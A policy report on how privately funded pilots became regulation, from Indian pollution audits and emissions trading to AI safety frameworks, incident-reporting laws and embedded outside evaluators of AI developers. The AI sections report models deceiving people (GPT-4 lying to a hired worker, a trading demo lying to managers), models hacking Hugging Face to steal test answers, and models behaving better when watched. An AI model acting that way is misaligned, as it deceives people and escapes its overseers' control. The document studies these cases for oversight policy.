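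A companion trial supports this explanation. The board used retired staff to raise its own inspections of some plants from about two to four a year. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for both trials, reports that the extra visits led to more citations. But the researchers later concluded that compliance had improved only slightly. The board had already been sending its own inspectors to the worst offenders. The extra visits were assigned by lottery and mostly found smaller violations, which the board rarely punished.

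The audit trial was only partly privately funded. Its supporters were 3ie (funded by foundations and aid agencies), the International Growth Centre (which relies on British aid money), the US National Science Foundation, and research programmes at Harvard and MIT. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### When the audited party pays

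Audited companies normally hire their own auditors, as they did in Gujarat. Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and AI developers usually choose who evaluates their models. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. When the US Congress reformed corporate auditing in 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

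Concern for reputation may restrain auditors under the usual arrangement, because a large accounting firm could lose its other clients after a scandal over one. Duflo and colleagues accept that this helps in markets with a few big auditors, but they note that the credit rating business was just as concentrated and still failed.

A better objection is that some audits require long familiarity with the client. Measuring a chimney's emissions takes a day, but understanding a bank's accounts can take years, so a new auditor every year might miss more than one who depends on the bank. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. An outside body could still choose the auditor and set the fee.

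### What the regulator kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, before the paper came out. Because a court had created the audit scheme, the changes also needed court approval, which came in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee.

J-PAL describes this as a scale-up of the tested reforms, but the regulator left out an important part, the on-site repeat checks. The board had still not introduced them by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), and its officials looked over the audit reports themselves. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspects that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors stood in the way. The changes the board approved also did not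 include the bonus for accuracy.

New York made a similar choice when it took over the Manhattan Bail Project and stopped sending careful reminders. In Gujarat, the missing part is the repeat checks, which let a regulator find out whether the other parts are working. Without them, a plant can secretly pay its randomly assigned auditor for a good report, and nobody will have a second reading to compare with the auditor's.

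Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the audits' accuracy since 2015. In a survey that ended in January 2019, about 30% of large coal-burning plants in Surat were over the particulate limit, compared with 59% of the plants rechecked under the old system in 2010. But the two groups of plants are different, and the board was running other campaigns, so the audit reform may explain little of the difference.

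Other states studied the reform but did not change their own rules. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on versions of it, but neither had outside auditors beforehand, and both continued to let factories certify themselves. This fits DellaVigna and colleagues' finding that American cities were far more likely to improve a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one.

In August 2025, India's environment ministry issued national rules creating a profession of registered environmental auditors. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that the rules assign these auditors to firms at random. The Gujarat trial, published twelve years earlier, probably had some influence, since the ministry had previously encouraged states to copy Gujarat. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*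 warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### The Surat emissions market

Three of the four researchers then helped the same regulator test an emissions market, a different way of enforcing pollution limits. In such a market, the regulator caps total pollution and issues permits that add up to the cap. Plants can trade permits, but each must end the period with enough to cover its emissions.

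Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, give an example based on plants' actual bids. Two plants each emit 1,090 kilograms of particulates in a trading period. The first can cut emissions cheaply, so it reduces them to 366 kilograms and sells 724 permits. The second, for which cuts are expensive, buys 724 permits and emits 1,814 kilograms. Total pollution is unchanged, and both plants are better off.

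The researchers proposed such markets to Indian regulators in 2010, and J-PAL's *Reducing industrial pollution by establishing emissions trading markets* dates the preliminary work in Gujarat to 2012. A market needs continuous measurement of each plant's total emissions, but India had no technical standard for the monitors until 2013. The board then had to get the monitors installed and working, write trading rules, find a company to run the auctions and train the plants.

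The trial began in September 2019 with 318 large plants in Surat, mostly textile factories that burn coal. The board ordered all of them to install monitors. A lottery put 162 into the market and left 156 under the ordinary rules, which limit the concentration of particulates in chimney gas. The trial ended in April 2021 after a long break for the pandemic, and 292 plants provided usable data.

Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. They held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time. Before the trial, only 66% of them had met the ordinary limit, but the two figures measure different things, since a plant can't meet a concentration limit by buying permits.

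Predictable penalties probably explain much of the compliance. Each plant had to pay a deposit, and the board deducted a fine of twice the maximum permit price for every missing permit. Two plants held too few permits in the first period. One had not paid its deposit, so the board shut it down for two weeks, and the plant paid 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

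The trial does not show that trading by itself cut pollution. When permits proved cheap, the board lowered the cap from 280 tonnes a month to 170, so plants in the market also faced a stricter limit. The board could have tightened the ordinary rules instead, but it was already failing to enforce those.

An earlier lottery had decided which plants got monitors first, and the monitors alone had no effect on emissions. Under the ordinary rules, the board could use the readings to decide where to send inspectors, but only samples taken in person could support a penalty.

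The 11% cost saving is an estimate, based on 8,433 bids to buy and sell permits, of how much less the market would cost than the ordinary rules for the same total emissions. J-PAL's *The Impact of an Emissions Trading Scheme on Economic Growth* reports no change in what plants spent on controlling pollution. The two findings are compatible because plants in the market cut pollution more for about the same money. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that if extending the market across Surat cut industrial emissions by 30%, the benefits from longer lives would be worth at least 25 times the cost.

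The MacArthur Foundation, the US Agency for International Development, the Tata Center for Development at the University of Chicago and Yale's Economic Growth Center paid for the research. J-PAL later supported the expansion with funds for climate and air quality work, according to Greenstone and colleagues.

The board brought the control plants into the market in September 2022 and opened a second market in Ahmedabad a year later. By then the two markets covered about 400 plants. Both expansions came before the paper appeared in 2025, 13 years after the preliminary work began. Emissions Market Accelerator, an organisation the researchers helped to set up, lists four more markets in preparation, in Gujarat, Maharashtra, Rajasthan and Bihar.

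The trial left the board with working monitors, a trading platform and trained staff, so it had much of what it needed to carry on. The factories seem to have been won over too, since many plants in the control group asked to join, according to *Reducing air pollution*, a podcast about the study. Once they joined, researchers no longer had a comparison group in Surat, which makes it much harder to tell whether the cut in emissions has lasted.

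### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

In arms control, the inspected party is a state, which no regulator can compel. Private groups have sometimes shown that an inspection was possible before governments would agree to one.

In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether they could verify limits on underground nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty capped tests at 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken it. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the waves it sends through the ground. The strength of those waves also depends on the rock they cross, and American scientists had few measurements from near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

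In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. The group raised private money for the American side. By July, seismologists from American universities were recording in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests the previous August, so it gave up little by allowing the monitoring. After it resumed testing in early 1987, it made the scientists switch off their instruments during explosions.

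The stations still produced useful data. They showed that rock in the region carries seismic waves very efficiently, so an explosion there looks larger from a distance than the same explosion in Nevada. This supported the view of scientists who thought the US government had overestimated the size of Soviet tests.

In 1988 the two governments ran their own joint experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In 1990 they agreed on new verification rules that allowed on-site measurement and seismic stations inside the other country, and the 1974 treaty came into force.

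People still dispute how much credit the private project deserves. Its supporters say it broke a long-standing Soviet refusal to admit foreign monitors. But Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a test ban and had his own reasons to open the site, and the two governments might have reached the same agreement without the scientists. In the joint experiment, the US government mainly promoted a different technique, which uses a cable buried near the bomb to measure the shock wave. The project also could not show whether seismic stations would detect a small test that a country was trying to hide, and the main objection to a complete ban was that they might not.

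### The nuclear fuel bank

Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A country that fears losing its foreign fuel supply has a reason, or an excuse, to build its own enrichment plants. One proposed answer was an international reserve of reactor fuel, which governments had discussed for decades but not created.

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit founded by the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn, offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) $50 million towards such a reserve. The investor Warren Buffett provided the money. The offer depended on governments adding another $100 million, in cash or uranium, and on the agency agreeing to set up the reserve.

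The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway had met the target by 2009, after the Initiative extended its deadline. The agency's board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Kazakhstan agreed in 2015 to host it, and the fuel arrived in 2019, 13 years after the offer. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for one full load of a large reactor.

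The fuel bank used private money as a conditional offer that governments had to match. It was not a pilot, because nobody tested anything on a small scale first. The promise of money came from a private donor, whereas in Singapore Tan and Samdin had asked a large public-minded funder to promise money if a private pilot succeeded.

Governments clearly paid for and built the bank, but it is much less certain whether it has discouraged any country from enriching uranium. Some developing countries feared that richer ones would use it as a reason to deny them the technology, so the agency's rules do not require a country to give up enrichment to use the bank. Commercial suppliers have continued to deliver, and no country is known to have drawn on the reserve. Iran, the country that most worried the bank's supporters, went on enriching. The Emirates renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with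 the United States, but that was to get American nuclear technology, before the bank existed.

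## AI safety frameworks and incident reporting: from voluntary practice to law

Gujarat's regulator adopted part of its audit reform about four years after the trial ended. AI safety frameworks went from a non-profit's proposal to state law in two years without a trial. Lawmakers created the legal duty to report AI incidents just as quickly, in the same bills.

### A non-profit's proposal

The idea of a safety framework owes most to METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do. In 2023 METR was still a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the team proposed that each developer publish a policy explaining:

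- which dangerous abilities its current safeguards could not handle
- which safeguards it was relying on to prevent a catastrophe
- how it would test for early signs of those abilities
- whether it would pause if the abilities arrived before better safeguards did
- how outsiders could check that it kept its word, and how it would go about changing the policy

If tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer could not release the model, even to its own staff, until it could reliably block that use. If the developer also couldn't protect the model from theft, it would have to stop developing other models with the same ability.

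METR called these policies a "testbed" for later regulation. Companies would learn which tests and safeguards were practical, and governments could then draw on their experience and hire some of their staff. METR expected that voluntary promises would not be enough, and thought outsiders would want stricter standards than developers set for themselves. The plan resembles a privately funded pilot, except that nobody arranged to measure whether developers with a policy behaved more safely than those without one.

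Private donors funded the team. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) records a two-year grant of $1.25 million to the parent organisation, on the advice of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, announced $1.4 million for the team. One purpose was to "create metrics that labs can make commitments around", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $3.2 million for the same team from a grant round funded by the Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The last two sums may overlap.

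METR has not accepted money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. But one of its donors, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so he had a stake in the first company to publish an AI safety framework.

### Company versions, Seoul and the EU code

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, a week before METR's proposal came out. Anthropic's policy defined four safety levels, according to AISafety.info, with stricter safeguards at each one. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company chose its own thresholds and tests, so the policies would have been hard to compare.

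In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit held by the British and South Korean governments in Seoul. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They copied METR's strongest element, agreeing not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them and no common standard for setting the thresholds. The oldest framework was then eight months old, so the governments had hardly any experience to draw on. By March 2025, 12 of the eventual 20 signatories had published a framework.

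The European Union had already passed a law, the AI Act, that requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's requirements either way. The code uses the format companies had already developed, a written framework with risk thresholds, and also requires signatories to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The first draft listed six risks that every signatory must assess. The final version kept four (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and removed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research from the compulsory list.

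The drafters relied on expert judgement and on what companies were already doing. METR, which designed the prototype, now also helps a government apply it, under a small contract to advise the AI Office on measuring loss of control.

### California's working group

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that a California-only approach might be justified but "must be based on empirical evidence and science." He asked three academic leaders for advice, and their working group reported in June 2025.

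*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from what an international panel of scientists had called the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their rules may prove useless, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late to prevent harm. The working group therefore favoured rules that produce evidence. Developers would disclose their safety practices, independent researchers would get legal protection to test models, and a system would collect reports of accidents. The group thought the science of testing AI was too young for it to insist on the randomised trials used in medicine, so it also counted historical cases and simulations as evidence.

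Three of its cases were meant to show that safety rules need not damage an industry:

- **Seat belts.** Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, over the industry's opposition. They have since saved more than 8,900 American lives a year.
- **Building codes.** California dictates even the height of a stair, at most 7.5 inches, and builders still put up houses every day.
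- **Pesticides.** Regulators judge each product on toxicity studies, review it as knowledge improves, and allow exceptions in emergencies so that farmers don't lose a crop.

The cases support that conclusion, but they only weakly support regulating ahead of the evidence. Officials could count road deaths and compare people who wore seat belts with people who did not. Engineers revised building codes after fires and earthquakes showed which rules had failed. Pesticide regulation requires studies before permission, the opposite order from AI frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that these products are easier to confine to one place than software.

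The working group's cases of companies misleading the public fit AI better. Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful and spent decades casting doubt on it. Oil companies modelled global warming accurately but told the public that it was uncertain. The working group drew from these cases the principle of "trust but verify", meaning that developers should disclose what they know, but that disclosure is insufficient unless someone independent checks it.

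### What SB 53 kept

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the working group's advice. Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. They must publish and follow a framework describing their thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and plans for incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

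The law does not set any of the thresholds. It also leaves out METR's pause, so a developer has to stop only if its own framework commits it to stopping. The developer can change that framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The bill lost several other provisions before becoming law, including independent audits from 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million, protection for contractors who report wrongdoing, and the attorney general's power to adjust which companies the law covers (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The law therefore adopts the working group's "trust" but omits independent audits, the strongest form of its "verify".

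Nearly all the evidence cited in the committee's analysis is about the dangers of AI. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students using chatbots took an hour to identify four viruses that might cause a pandemic. Researchers who altered a drug-discovery system to favour toxic molecules got 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. During testing, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. These results are good reasons for concern, but they don't help anyone judge whether a published framework makes such harms less likely.

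Supporters relied more on the fact that companies had already accepted the idea. The bill's sponsors wrote that its requirements were minimal compared with "what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). One sponsor was Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of the campaign that funded Stockton's cash trial. Anthropic supported the bill, as did the Future of Life Institute, which had helped fund METR's early work. As with the Mott Foundation and matched savings, a donor had supported both the prototype and the campaign to adopt it.

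### New York copies the text

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final text lowered the fines and dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that had appeared in earlier drafts. Andrews, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that pressure from the technology industry contributed to the cuts.

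The final amendments use California's thresholds and its wording on frameworks, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators introduced them on January 6, 2026, five days after California's law, SB 53, took effect, too early for any results from it to have influenced them. Newsom had promoted SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, and New York treated it as one. Illinois has since passed a similar law that does require outside audits, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

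| Step | Must a developer stop if its safeguards fall short? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Yes, with an exception if rivals race ahead | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, by its own thresholds | None |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, 2026 | Only if its own framework requires it | Up to $1 million per violation |
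| New York, 2027 | Only if its own framework requires it | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

The American laws gave frameworks legal force but left out the general promise to stop. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. No Californian agency has as much power to write rules.

### Reporting incidents

Private groups started collecting AI incidents before governments required anyone to report them. The engineer Sean McGregor built the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020 with the support of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies. Anyone can submit a case in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and editors group the press reports about it. The database now covers more than a thousand incidents. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly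 rich countries, started a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news from around the world.

Neither has access to companies' internal information. Both depend on what journalists notice, so a rising count may mean more harm, wider use of AI or more coverage. They are useful for finding examples but measure risk poorly.

The California working group drew mainly on older public reporting systems. Aircraft pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme, and doctors report reactions to vaccines. The group recommended compulsory reports from developers combined with voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 adopted both. The private databases were therefore more forerunners of the legal duty than pilots for it. California also rejected the databases' most useful feature for outsiders, naming the company.

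| System | Who reports | Deadline | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | None | Each incident, with names |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | None | Each incident, with links to the news |
| EU code | Developers | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No routine publication |
| California | Developers must, the public may | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | A yearly anonymous summary, from January 2027 |
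| New York | Developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | A yearly anonymous summary, from January 2028 |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. In California, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer can also count, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke deception. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but legislators limited some categories to cases where harm had occurred.

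That choice had consequences within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of models it was testing, and they spent several days hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The aim was to steal the answers to the test, according to a letter from a group of state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply and that Wiener now calls this a mistake. The attorneys general instead relied on older laws, telling OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy statutes (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

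In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Aviation authorities learn a great deal from near misses because crashes are rare. California's definition of a reportable incident excludes most near misses, so the state's first summary may contain very few incidents. If it does, readers won't be able to tell whether developers were careful or the definition was too narrow.

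### Have frameworks changed what companies do?

Nobody has published a study that compares developers with and without frameworks, or the same developers before and after adopting one. The evidence is limited to individual episodes, and the most encouraging comes from Anthropic. In February 2025 the company reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. METR's design was meant to work this way, with a threshold, an early warning and a response before release. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result, and a cautious company might have added the safeguards without a framework.

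A less encouraging case came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said the company had not applied the special safeguards that the framework called for on models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI rejected that reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It argued that the safeguards were needed only in narrower circumstances, which it had tried to clarify in the model's safety report.

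Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were not ready. It said it would delay only if it thought it was ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy.

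METR had foreseen this pressure. Its 2023 proposal allowed a developer to continue if rivals were racing ahead, provided that it first pressed governments to act and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The companies kept the exception but with milder conditions. The early tests were crude, and some of the revisions reflect real learning, which was the purpose of a testbed. But the promise to stop, which could cost a company more than any other, lasted less than three years at the first company to make it.

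Anthropic's revision came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law requires a company to explain such a change but does not prevent it.

Of the three tests, frameworks have clearly passed only the one on adoption. Nobody measured whether the voluntary versions made AI safer, so there is no pilot effect to compare with results under the law. Incident reporting is in the same position, because the databases showed that outsiders could collect reports but not that doing so reduced harm.

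### Legislating before the evidence

The best argument for legislating before a trial is that AI develops quickly. A trial can take more than a decade, as the Surat emissions market did, whereas AI models went from holding conversations to hacking companies in less than four years. A government that had waited for a trial of frameworks would still have no law, and companies would have been free to drop their frameworks. The cost was also low. California's justice department expected its share of the work to cost about $2 million a year, and developers were already writing most of the required documents.

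Supporters can also argue that disclosure produces evidence. The Midas Project could check OpenAI's conduct against specific promises only because the company had published a framework, and the law made breaching that framework punishable.

Critics doubt that this is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 against ten principles, finds only partial or vague agreement, and questions whether rules centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. Gujarat's old audits are a warning, because they hid most violations even though they were checked more than developers' accounts of their own safeguards have been. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a related fear, "transparency washing", in which developers publish documents instead of changing anything.

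The law may also discourage the clear promises it depends on. A company that commits to a precise test and response can be fined for missing either, whereas it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" its options. OpenAI's ambiguous sentence was a liability in February, but a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that an even vaguer one would have been safer. Nobody has yet measured whether frameworks have become less specific since January 2026, though anyone could, because the old versions are still public.

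Adopting teacher evaluation measures before there was evidence for them went badly, and New York also copied the wording of California's AI law before there was evidence for it. But the AI laws cost much less than the teacher evaluation measures and are easier to reverse.

Speed and cost were good reasons to pass a reporting law in 2025, but poor reasons for the cuts legislators made to it. Audits and a wider definition of an incident would have cost developers more, but they were the provisions most likely to show whether the rest of the law was working. New York can still make up for some of these cuts without a new bill, because its office may require further reports, including more information after an incident. California's legislature would have to vote again to widen the definition.

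## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies

California and New York both removed compulsory outside audits from their AI bills before passing them. Outside groups have tested the strongest models since 2023, but only with the developers' permission. The developers have therefore decided which models the testers see and how much they can publish, and have sometimes paid them. In October 2026 a group of testers moved into a developer's offices, which is the closest AI oversight has come to a pilot of auditing.

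### From donor-funded testers to government institutes

The early testers were small groups funded by donations. The team that examined GPT-4 for OpenAI became a separate non-profit, METR, in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Apollo Research, a British group that looks for models that deceive the people in charge of them, started in May 2023. Apollo Research (2024) describes a demonstration the group built for the British government's AI summit in November 2023, in which a language model playing a stock trader acted on an inside tip and then lied about it to its managers.

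Britain announced an AI Safety Institute at the summit, a government body with its own technical staff and an initial £100 million. The United States set up a smaller institute within its standards agency, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested a new Claude model before its release. Neither institute initially had the legal power to require companies to provide their models.

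Governments built their own teams and bought some of the donor-funded groups' expertise, rather than taking the groups over as New York City had taken over the bail project. The British institute hired Apollo to develop tests for deception, and METR lists the institute among its funders. Adoption has been less secure in the United States. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name.

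OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with private testers. Testers needed the company's written approval before publishing anything, and the contract terms were confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and it said that no payment depended on the results.

Most of these tests also came shortly before a model's release. Tests at that stage would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the models involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers come from models a company uses internally, long before customers see them. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such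 as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a tester with access only to the finished model can't examine them.

### METR's six staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR staff received company hardware, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks.

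The Japanese journalist 春夏冬's article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic gave six METR staff members employee-level internal access. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models. It withholds the designs because METR also works with competitors and because they seldom matter for judging risk. The six work under an enforceable contract, and METR keeps the rest of its staff away from their work, including people on other Anthropic projects.

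Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain kinds of information, but they can say publicly whether the removals were justified. Evaluators at the top level have the same publication rights and see almost as much as an employee does. METR is the only evaluator at that level so far.

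Even at the top level, Anthropic decides which passages fall into the categories it can cut, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A reader's main protection is therefore METR's right to say what it was able to see. METR's donors pay for the work, but Anthropic provides the equipment and office.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, has had more limited access. In July 2026 it published a trial review of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk. It received the unedited report and 110 pages of supporting material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company's conclusions, though Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review.

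### What METR was able to publish

METR's recent reviews show how much these rights matter. On October 20, it published a review of Anthropic's August report on the danger from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR had started the review under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove anything. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic did neither.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe in mid-July had been low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave Anthropic's safeguards little credit. It also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. The private version of the report contained real examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged the monitoring to be weaker than the public version suggested.

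On November 5 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. AP (2026) reported the main finding, that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the set categories described three weeks before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

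METR could say that this had happened, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how far the conclusion depends on evidence they can't see, but they still have to trust METR.

The study did correct a misleading impression. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version gave a best estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

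### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each agreement is much narrower in scope than METR's at Anthropic.

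| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish | What the company can remove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Its own analysis, without approval | Set categories of information, as judged by Anthropic | METR, from donations |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports | Confidential information | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment |
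| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Its own findings | Confidential information | METR, from donations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, covering released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce, with computing paid for by OpenAI |
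| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work proceeds | Confidential information | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and can examine copies of the model saved during training.

Apollo has sent six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits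 its conclusions.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will see at least one model OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' written reasoning and many records of earlier tests. Transluce can ask for more and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about the internal model, so the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the kind of model that caused the Hugging Face attack. But a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

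Goodfire's work looks least like an audit. Its researchers study the internal workings of models, and their main readers will be OpenAI staff. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

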